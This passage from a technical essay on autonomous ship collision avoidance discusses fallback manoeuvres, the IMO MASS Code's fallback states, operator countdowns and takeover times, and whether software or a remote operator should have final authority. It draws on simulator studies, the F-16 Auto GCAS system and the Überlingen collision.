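3. Store it aboard, with its latest starting time, where it will survive a failure of the main planner.
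4. Replace it whenever a newer one passes the checks.
5. Start it if a trigger occurs.

In the crossing encounter, the ships come about 44 metres closer during each of the planner's five-second steps, so a fallback computed one step ago is still valid. But they come 1.4 miles closer in five minutes, so if the software stops producing valid replacements, it should start the stored manoeuvre before it expires or switch to one that needs less room.

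One trigger for the minimum-risk manoeuvre is the operator not answering the software's proposed manoeuvre before the time left falls to the chosen safety margin.

Responding to a lost connection takes more judgement. The ship need not change course if the connection drops for ten seconds in open water. During the crossing encounter, however, a lost connection means the operator may not be able to answer, so own ship might as well begin the 30-degree turn immediately, because waiting only reduces the passing distance.

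The software should also start the manoeuvre when conditions fall outside its design limits, such as a maximum wave height or a minimum number of working sensors. It can detect a breach only if somebody has programmed the limit. A low certainty figure could be another trigger, but the figure may stay high when the software has missed a vessel.

A fallback that triggers too readily also causes problems. Huang and van Gelder cite reports that officers in busy waters switch off CPA-based collision alarms because they sound so often. An unnecessary fallback is worse than an unnecessary alarm because the ship turns or stops and other crews have to respond.

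The US Air Force has used a similar cycle on F-16 fighters since 2014. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, repeatedly predicts the path of a standard recovery, in which the aircraft rolls its wings level and pulls up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When it is almost too late to recover, the system flies the manoeuvre for a pilot who may be unconscious or concentrating on something else, then returns control. It waits this long to avoid interfering with deliberate low flying.

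Auto GCAS shows that an automatic fallback can work in service without waiting for the pilot's approval. But it avoids the ground, which does not move or have right of way, and the pilot is still aboard to take back control afterwards. A ship has to act earlier so that other crews can see its turn in time, and it may have nobody to return control to.

### A duplicate ashore for short interruptions

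When the connection fails, the operator's radar and camera pictures go blank and own ship disappears from the chart. The software aboard then makes all decisions. Porathe's duplicate of that software runs in the remote operations centre and is meant to keep the operator informed during a short interruption.

Before the interruption, the duplicate receives the same data as the software aboard, including other ships' AIS and information from traffic centres ashore, so it should reach the same decisions. Afterwards it has to simulate the ship, but it might still receive AIS signals through other vessels or coastal radio and use them to correct some of its predictions.

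The two copies can still diverge quickly. Suppose they lose contact at the start of the crossing encounter, and the ship's radar then shows the other vessel beginning to turn to port. The software aboard might slow to 6 knots while the duplicate, without that radar data, turns its simulated ship to 030 degrees. After five minutes, the simulated position would be 0.6 miles from the real one. These manoeuvres were close in both the cost and the probability calculations, so a small difference in data could change which one is chosen.

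Sending the stored fallback ashore at each refresh would help. If the operator knows that own ship will turn to 030 degrees when the connection fails, the duplicate needs to predict only how the turn progresses. The ship would need to keep to that manoeuvre unless it became unsafe, even if the planner later found a slightly better one. It seems reasonable to give up a little efficiency so that the people ashore know where the ship is going, especially if they have to warn other vessels.

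### What the IMO code requires

The MASS Code is still voluntary (US Coast Guard notice, Maritime Commons, *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface*, 2026), and its duties use the word "should". IMO plans to gather experience before it adopts a mandatory version, expected by July 2030, so the wording may change.

Porathe and the DNV guideline for autonomous ships use the term "minimum-risk condition", whereas IMO defines a "fallback state". IMO's definition depends on the ship's *operational envelope*, which describes what the ship can do and the conditions in which it can operate safely.

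| Term in the Code | Meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded state | A departure from normal operation that could lead to a fallback state | One camera fails, but the remaining sensors are sufficient |
| Fallback state | A predefined state that the ship enters when it cannot stay within its envelope | The ship leaves a traffic lane and holds its position |
| Unsafe state | The ship is outside its envelope without being in a fallback state, or has exceeded its capabilities in a way that could directly cause an accident | The ship continues at 12 knots with no working radar |

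The "fallback response" is broader than a minimum-risk manoeuvre because it includes entering the fallback state, remaining in it safely and recovering from it. The fallback response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment. The fallback state should not create an intolerable risk, which is a weaker requirement than achieving the lowest attainable risk. If the ship's condition deteriorates beyond the fallback state, a contingency plan applies.

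Both the state and the response should be predefined, and people should be able to test the response. This is hard to reconcile with a manoeuvre that the software recomputes every few seconds. A designer could define a small set of tested responses, such as a 30-degree turn, a 60-degree turn, a stop and a departure from a traffic lane, and have the software choose among them and calculate the details for the encounter.

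The Code also doesn't make clear whether a ship should enter a fallback state when its operator doesn't answer a proposal. It ties fallback to leaving the operational envelope, and a ship with an unanswered proposal may still be inside its envelope. But the envelope also covers how people and systems divide their tasks, so the designer can include a deadline for the operator's answer. Missing that deadline would then be a clear reason to enter a fallback state.

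Without such a limit, the Code relies heavily on the operator. It states that people responsible for the ship should always be "able and prepared" to take over, and should have ample time and enough information to understand the situation. Bainbridge's argument about skills and attention suggests that an operator will often be unprepared after months of reliable automation. In the crossing encounter, the operator may not have ample time either.

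The rules for cars are more explicit. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a request to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre. A severe failure can start the manoeuvre sooner. In the regulation's original version, the manoeuvre brought the car to a standstill in its lane. Stopping there has the same drawback as MUNIN's rule.

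Ten seconds is less than the 27 seconds that drivers often needed in the research cited by Saghafian and colleagues, so the car has to be able to act alone. A fixed limit is practical on a road because a car can nearly always brake. A ship's limit has to depend on the encounter, because a five-minute wait could be harmless in open water but disastrous near another vessel.

### Fallbacks that share the same mistake

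A fallback computed from the software's list of vessels can steer own ship into a vessel missing from that list. In the example of the undetected fishing boat, an immediate 30-degree turn points own ship straight at the boat. A 60-degree turn begun just under six minutes into the encounter also points own ship at the boat, and own ship reaches it about six minutes later. The software would have checked both turns and found them safe because the boat was not on its list.

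Under the Code, mitigation should consist mainly of independent layers and account for events that affect several systems at once. If the risk assessment shows a need for it, more than one independent fallback state should be available at any time during normal operation. Two turns computed from the same incomplete list would not meet the purpose of this rule, even if they were stored on separate computers. Porathe's duplicate ashore has the same limitation, because it runs the same software on the same data and is likely to repeat the onboard system's mistakes.

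A separate check of the traffic can provide independence. Before the ship turns, a simpler program could look for radar echoes along the planned track, whether or not the main software counts them as vessels. It might detect the fishing boat, but it would also react to waves and rain that the main software had rightly ignored, so a single echo should not cancel an urgent turn. The software could instead treat the echo as a reason to prefer slowing down, if slowing down also avoids the known traffic.

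A manoeuvre that depends on less information can also help. Wherever own ship stops on its northward track, it stays at least a mile from the fishing boat, even though the software has not detected the boat. Slowing to 6 knots on the same track is equally safe for the boat. Both manoeuvres keep clear of the other vessel if own ship begins early enough. They are not safe in every situation, as the ship following at 16 knots shows, but they do not take own ship into water that the software may have assessed wrongly.

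The ship also needs a way to carry out the manoeuvre when equipment fails. Under the Code, the ship should have another way to operate safely if the autonomous navigation system fails. It should also remain under control or enter a fallback state after a fire in any single compartment directly linked to control. A fallback stored on a separate computer does not achieve this if both computers depend on the same power supply or send their commands through the same damaged cable.

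### What the operator should see of the fallback

The operator needs to know what the ship will do if they don't answer, when the manoeuvre will begin and where the ship will end up. In the crossing encounter, a useful line would be "No answer by 4.8 minutes: turn to 030, pass at 1 mile or more, then return to route at 6 knots." The distance and the deadline allow for a slow turn and an error of one knot in the other vessel's speed. If the fallback is the same as the proposed manoeuvre, the display does not need to draw a second track.

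If the fallback is different, the display should draw it separately and label it. Wärtsilä's AIM system showed some navigators a 360-degree emergency turn without a label, and they took it for an ordinary alternative. An operator who made the same mistake with a fallback might order the ship to stop in a traffic lane when a small turn would have been enough.

The display should also list the sensors the fallback relies on. If an operator sees that the proposal and the fallback use the same vessel list, they have a reason to compare that list with the radar picture. When no stored manoeuvre passes the checks, the display should show this clearly instead of leaving an old one on the screen.

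The Code's examples of events that call for an alert include entering a fallback state, recognising the need for one and being unable to enter one. The last is the most urgent, because the ship may then have no safe action it can take alone. Operators should also be able to see the state of the connection and whether the ship has left its operational envelope.

Colour could distinguish these states at a glance. In *Comments on document MSC 109/5* (2024), the Republic of Korea and the International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' association, proposed yellow for a fallback state and red for an accident state. Red would mean the ship could not return to its operational envelope despite its fallback response, or an emergency had seriously affected its seaworthiness. IMO's adopted chapter on fallback states does not include these colours. A designer who uses them should put them on a separate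 status panel, because Porathe's display already uses yellow and red for manoeuvres that break the COLREGs.

An operator supervising several ships needs to see when a single fault affects more than one of them. If a remote operations centre loses its connection to six ships, all six may need their fallbacks at once. The Code treats an abnormal situation affecting more than one ship as an alarm, and calls for screens that sort alerts by ship and let operators pass some ships to another station. If the whole centre has lost contact, a second centre needs to already have the stored fallbacks, or its staff will have to work out where six ships are going before they can help any of them.

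## The countdown, the override and who has the final say

A stored fallback determines what the ship does if nobody answers. The designer still has to decide how long the ship should wait for an answer, and whether the operator's command or the software's takes priority when they conflict.

### Approval or veto

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a US Army study of convoys, summarises a ten-level scale of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. At the fifth level, the system carries out its suggestion only if a person approves it. At the sixth, the person has a set time to veto the suggestion before the system carries it out.

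In the crossing encounter, the approval arrangement would work like this:

1. The software proposes the turn to 030 degrees, and own ship stays on its present course.
2. The operator studies the traffic and the proposal.
3. Own ship turns if the operator approves, and otherwise holds its course.

Under the veto arrangement, the steps are:

1. The software announces the turn and either begins it or starts a countdown.
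2. The operator studies the traffic and the plan.
3. Own ship completes the turn unless the operator orders something else.

Both arrangements give much the same result if the operator answers promptly, but they differ if the operator doesn't answer. The table shows the difference for a system that has no separate fallback and begins its turn at once.

| If the operator doesn't answer | Approval | Veto |
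|---|---|---|
| The software has read the traffic correctly | Own ship holds course and passes the other vessel at 0.21 miles | Own ship turns and passes at 1.72 miles |
| The software has missed the fishing boat | Own ship passes the boat at 1 mile and the other vessel at 0.21 | Own ship heads for the boat and reaches it in ten minutes |

The veto is therefore safer if the software's plan is usually better than doing nothing. That is likely when own ship has to give way, because holding course is then almost always wrong. If own ship is the stand-on vessel, the default should at first be to hold course.

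An approval system with a timed fallback becomes a veto system when the time runs out, so the main choice is how early the ship should act. Porathe would let the ship act immediately. In the crossing encounter, waiting 4.8 minutes, the calculated fallback deadline, would reduce the passing distance from 1.72 to 1.37 miles, even if the ship could turn instantly.

But an early start also changes the operator's alternatives. Suppose own ship turns to 030 degrees at once, and the operator overrules the software five minutes later. The constant-velocity formulas give these passing distances:

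| Operator's order | If given at the start | If given after five minutes on 030° |
|---|---|---|
| Steer north at 12 knots | 0.21 miles | 0.66 miles |
| Steer north at 6 knots | 2.06 miles | 1.95 miles |
| Steer 330° at 12 knots | 1.31 miles | 0.45 miles |

Slowing down is still a good alternative after five minutes, but the port turn has become much worse. If the ship can act first, the display must keep recalculating the alternatives from the ship's current position, or the operator may choose one that no longer works.

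### What the countdown should show

The countdown on Porathe's alarm display shows what the software will do if the operator doesn't decide in time. With only a timer, the operator would know to hurry but not whether failing to respond would lead to a turn, a stop or no change.

Porathe's rule against split-second decisions sets a minimum of one minute, which should be counted from when the alert reaches the operator. If the software detects a vessel late and has only 20 seconds to avoid it, a 20-second countdown would technically involve the operator but give them almost no chance to make a sound decision.

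The countdown should end when the ship will act, rather than at the closest point. In the crossing encounter, a countdown to the closest point would start at 21 minutes, although the operator has only 4.8 minutes to start the 30-degree turn with the chosen margins. The display could show the time to the closest point elsewhere.

That moment can change as new measurements arrive. Without the allowance for an error in the other vessel's speed, the deadline for ordering the turn would be 6.9 minutes. If the software first assumed a speed of 12 knots and then measured 11, the countdown would suddenly drop by two minutes. Starting with the cautious deadline would make such jumps less common. If the time still has to be shortened, the display should give the reason, or the operator may think the timer is faulty.

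The operator also needs a button to start the manoeuvre early. Without one, an operator who agrees with the plan has to either wait for the countdown to finish or take manual control to begin the same turn sooner.

A countdown could still make decisions worse, because an operator who sees the seconds running out may accept the default without checking it.

### Where the time goes

An operator has to notice the alert, understand the situation and choose an action, and then the ship has to respond. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues give a rough idea of how long the first two steps take. They asked 47 master mariners about occasions when a junior officer had called them to the bridge. For the captain, this is a little like being suddenly called to help an automated ship.

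The captains estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances, to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. The table applies the emergency figure to the crossing encounter, where own ship must begin to follow its new course within 9.9 minutes to pass at least a mile from the other vessel.

| Use of the time | Minutes |
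|---|---|
| Noticing the alert (assumed) | 0.5 |
| Understanding the situation (captains' average) | 2.9 |
| Deciding (assumed) | 1.0 |
| Ship's response to the order | 3.0 |
| Margin for an error of one knot in the other vessel's speed | 2.1 |
| **Total** | **9.5** |

This leaves 0.4 minutes, or 24 seconds, to spare. Nine of the 47 captains said they needed five minutes in an emergency. An operator who took that long would miss the deadline by 1.7 minutes. The vessels would then pass about 0.12 miles closer together, which would not necessarily cause a collision, but the example has only one other vessel and plenty of open water.

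The survey figures are only a rough guide to remote operations. The captains' estimates include the walk to the bridge, which an operator already at a console would not have to make. But a captain arriving on the bridge can look out of the window and talk to the officer there. The estimates also come from memory, and people may remember being quicker than they were.

The captains reported having about 10.3 minutes before it was too late to act in their most recent emergency, and 8.1 minutes in their most stressful one. Yet they took almost the same time to respond in both, 3.2 and 3.1 minutes. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that captains come as fast as they can and find out how urgent the problem is when they arrive. A countdown would show a remote operator immediately how urgent the problem is.

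In the most stressful emergencies, 27 of 37 captains rated the officer's handover as effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge's automatic messages and alarms. A remote operator may have only automatic messages, so those messages need to include what a good officer would explain, such as what has happened, what the ship is doing about it and how long is left.

### Whether people intervene at the right time

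A veto protects the ship only if operators use it when the plan is bad and leave good plans alone. Madsen and colleagues measured whether operators did this in their simulator experiment with the seven deck-officer students whose opinions about the system appeared earlier. Students could veto the suggested route by taking over from the autopilot, which otherwise followed it. The manoeuvre came one to two minutes after the alert.

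The researchers chose the eight scenarios from records of 1,010 real ferry crossings. Three experts independently judged the suggested manoeuvres, and the method excludes any scenario where experts disagree about whether the operator should intervene. The researchers then compared the students' actions with the experts' judgements, using two measures:

sensitivity = necessary interventions made in time / all cases where intervention was necessary

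specificity = cases correctly left alone / all cases where intervention was unnecessary

An operator who always intervenes has a sensitivity of 100 per cent and a specificity of zero, so neither measure is enough alone. One student came close to this, intervening in all four scenarios that needed it and three of the four that did not. Another intervened only twice, so must have missed at least two of the four necessary interventions.

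Results also varied widely between scenarios. In one, all seven students correctly intervened. In another, five took over from a plan that the experts considered good, and two of them created a close encounter with another ship. They did not realise this, and afterwards described their actions and their awareness of the situation as adequate. That scenario was unusual because a ferry with right of way gave way to a larger cruise ship.

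Students who felt they understood the system's reasoning did not make noticeably better decisions about when to intervene. The experiment had only seven participants and could easily have missed a connection, but the result is another reason not to rely on operators' own judgement of how well they understand a system.

Some students intervened within as little as 15 seconds of the alert. Several who intervened unnecessarily said they had wanted to carry out the manoeuvre as soon as possible. These interventions count as errors in the analysis, although the students may have agreed with the plan and disliked only the delay. A button to start the manoeuvre early would have let them avoid the delay.

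The experiment exaggerates how often an operator would need to intervene, since half the plans were poor. Suppose that a system makes one bad plan in 200, and that an operator stops 90 per cent of bad plans and lets 90 per cent of good ones proceed. In 2,000 encounters, the operator would stop nine of the ten bad plans but also interrupt 199 good ones. If only 5 per cent of those interruptions led to a near miss, the operator would cause about ten near misses while stopping nine bad plans. These figures are invented, and some of the bad plans would have ended in something worse than a near miss. But the example shows that as the software improves, unnecessary interventions become a larger share of the remaining risk.

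#### Twenty seconds or sixty

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested more of the conditions an operator ashore might face. Their 32 participants, all navigators or video gamers, each dealt with two simulated emergencies. In the first, the automation detected the problem and handed over control. In the second, the participant had to detect the problem and take over.

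The researchers varied five conditions:

| Condition | Compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Gamers and navigators | Neither group did better overall |
| Monitoring beforehand | 5 and 30 minutes | Affected boredom, with only minor effects on performance |
| Ships supervised | One and three | Worse with three |
| Time available | 20 and 60 seconds | Worse with less time |
| Decision support | Present and absent | Worse without it |

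The time result supports Porathe's rule against split-second decisions. The monitoring result offers limited reassurance, because Bainbridge expected attention to fail only after about 30 minutes, and a real watch lasts for hours. Every participant also had the handover before the takeover, so practice could hide some of the difference between them.

The finding about gamers comes from short emergencies, so operators may still need experience at sea. Saghafian and colleagues cite research on ship monitoring in which skilled operators were better at avoiding unnecessary interventions, even with several alarms active.

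### Complacency in the convoy experiments

The opposite error is to accept a bad plan. Wright and colleagues studied this in two experiments, one of which was the convoy experiment described earlier, each with 60 participants recruited through a university. The participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles while watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions from their command. A software agent suggested 18 route changes over three missions, and six were wrong. Messages from command contained the information needed to spot the mistakes.

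Participants in the first experiment had information only about their current route, while those in the second also had information about the suggested alternative. In each experiment, a third of the participants saw only the suggestion, a third also saw the reason for it, and a third also saw the reason and the age of the information behind it.

| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of six | Suggestion only | With reason | With reason and age of information |
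|---|---|---|---|
| Current route only | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Both routes | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |

Giving the agent's reasons reduced wrong acceptances from 54 to 19 per cent in the first experiment, but the differences in the second were not statistically significant. Participants in the second experiment knew about both routes and caught most mistakes without seeing the reasons. An operator whom the system calls in late is more like a participant in the first experiment, and probably needs the reasons more.

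Wright and colleagues interpret accepting a wrong suggestion as a sign of complacency, especially when the participant decided quickly. The decision times in the first experiment are weak evidence for this because they are inconsistent. The overall averages for wrong suggestions are 3 to 4 seconds, but the separate averages for correct and incorrect answers to those suggestions are all above 6 seconds.

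The participants in the second experiment also made the opposite mistake, rejecting between 26 and 32 per cent of the correct suggestions. On average they made about 13.3 correct choices out of 18, while someone who accepted every suggestion would have made 12. More information led people to refuse most bad changes of route, but also many good ones.

The convoy changed route only if the participant approved. Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, or the convoy would continue on its original route. Everyone acknowledged in time, and the simulation then paused until they decided. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how people decide during a running countdown, or whether they become more complacent when the system acts unless they object.

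### The dispute over final authority

Porathe asks whether the computer or the operator should have the final say, and leaves the question open.

The main argument for giving the operator the final say is that people can have information the software lacks, such as the position of a fishing boat it hasn't detected. Software that could refuse the operator's order would be most dangerous in these cases, because it would calculate that its own plan was safe.

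It would also be unfair to hold the master responsible, as the MASS Code does, for a manoeuvre that the master had tried to stop. Saghafian and colleagues point out that operators remain responsible for the consequences even as they become less involved in what the system does. Gunhild Sætren, a Norwegian safety professor quoted in Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, says that meaningful control "is not just a symbolic emergency button" and needs real authority, awareness and time.

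The first argument for giving the software the final say is that people fail. Porathe mentions accidents in which the officer on watch was asleep, drunk or not paying attention, while the ship's positioning system and electronic chart had enough information to show that the ship was heading for the shore. The students who created close encounters in the simulator were awake and trying to help, but they would have done better to leave the system alone.

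A countdown with a safe default can handle an operator who is asleep. The operator has given no order, so the software overrules no one by acting, and the operator's authority stays intact. Much the same applies when the connection fails, because the software then has the final say whatever the rules ashore prescribe. The dispute is over what should happen when an operator is awake and connected, and gives an order that the software predicts will end badly.

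### Überlingen

Aviation had to settle a similar dispute after a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter collided near Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002, killing all 71 people aboard.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects other aircraft and coordinates its instructions so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. According to the official German investigation, an air traffic controller in Zurich, who was working alone and covering two workstations, noticed too late that the two aircraft were converging at the same height. The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told them to climb and told the Boeing's crew to descend.

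The Boeing's crew descended, as TCAS had instructed. TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb, but they descended on the order of the controller, who did not know what TCAS had advised and repeated the order. The aircraft collided less than 40 seconds after the first TCAS instructions.

The investigators listed the controller's late order and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS instruction among the immediate causes. They also found that the international rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crew had no clear, consistent rule about which instruction to follow.

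The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, then made explicit that pilots must immediately follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend, even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must not manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the TCAS instruction. The pilots still fly the aircraft and can depart from the instruction in an emergency, but the controller cannot overrule it.

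A ship's operator should not always obey the software, even though TCAS deserves priority. TCAS has that priority partly because it coordinates both aircraft, whereas a collision-avoidance system at sea controls only its own ship. The other ship's crew expects that ship to follow the COLREGs and doesn't know the software's plan. TCAS also takes over when less than a minute is left, while the operator in the crossing encounter has several minutes.

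For ships, too, two instructions that are each reasonable can be dangerous together. In the crossing encounter, a 30-degree turn to either side keeps the ships more than a mile apart. But if the planner and the operator keep reversing each other's turns, own ship could continue roughly straight ahead towards a near miss. An override should therefore stop the planner from sending new commands until the operator hands back control, and the display should always show whether the planner or the operator is steering.

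### Warnings, delays and blocks

Designers can also limit the damage from a bad override without taking away the operator's authority.

The software can simulate an operator's override before carrying it out, and could warn the operator if it is unsafe. If the operator orders a port turn after five minutes on 030 degrees, the display could show "Passes ahead of the other vessel at 0.45 miles" and ask for confirmation. This takes a second or two and might have helped the students who did not realise they were creating a close encounter.

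The warning can be misleading when the operator knows more than the software. Suppose the operator notices the fishing boat after those five minutes, when it is one mile ahead, and orders own ship back to north. The software would warn that this reduces the passing distance to the other vessel from 1.72 to 0.66 miles. The warning is correct, but the order is still better than hitting the boat. A more helpful warning would add that also slowing to 6 knots would increase the distance to 1.95 miles. Own ship would then clear the boat by half a mile, and the operator would have a better manoeuvre without having to explain the order.

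Too many warnings would teach operators to confirm them without reading. The software should warn them only when an order would break a fixed safety limit or is clearly worse than keeping the present plan.

The software could delay the takeover, keeping control for a short time after the operator asks for it while the display shows the traffic and the current manoeuvre. This might prevent some of the hasty interventions seen in the simulator, and the ship would still have a plan while a new operator assesses the situation.

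The delay is dangerous if the operator is right. At 12 knots, own ship covers 0.1 miles in 30 seconds, which is half the distance to the fishing boat if the operator spots it 0.2 miles ahead. An order to stop or turn away from an obstacle should take effect at once. The delay suits a full transfer to manual control better, because the software can keep following its plan until the operator gives a first steering or speed order.

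The strongest restriction would prevent the operator from steering the ship onto land or a charted shoal. This seems easier to justify than blocking risky encounters with other ships, because a shoal does not move, whereas another ship's intentions have to be predicted.

It is difficult to decide when an action is certain to ground the ship. If the operator steers for a shoal two miles away at 12 knots, the ship will take ten minutes to reach it, and the operator may intend to turn after five. Grounding becomes certain only when the ship can no longer stop or turn away, and by then blocking the action is useless. To prevent the grounding, the software has to step in slightly earlier, based on a prediction that the operator will not stop or turn in time.

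The ground-avoidance system on F-16 fighters waits until almost the last moment to take over. A ship could do the same, warning the operator first and taking over only when it has just enough room left to stop or turn away. If the ship needs half a mile to stop, the software would have to act slightly more than half a mile from the hazard. It would also have to check that stopping or turning would not put the ship in another vessel's path.

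Such a block depends on an accurate position and chart. If the satellite position is wrong, the software might stop a ship in a safe channel or let it run aground outside one. The software should therefore compare the position with an independent source, such as radar or depth soundings, before it overrides the operator. The operator also needs a deliberate way to switch the block off, because a master may choose to beach a damaged ship to keep it from sinking.
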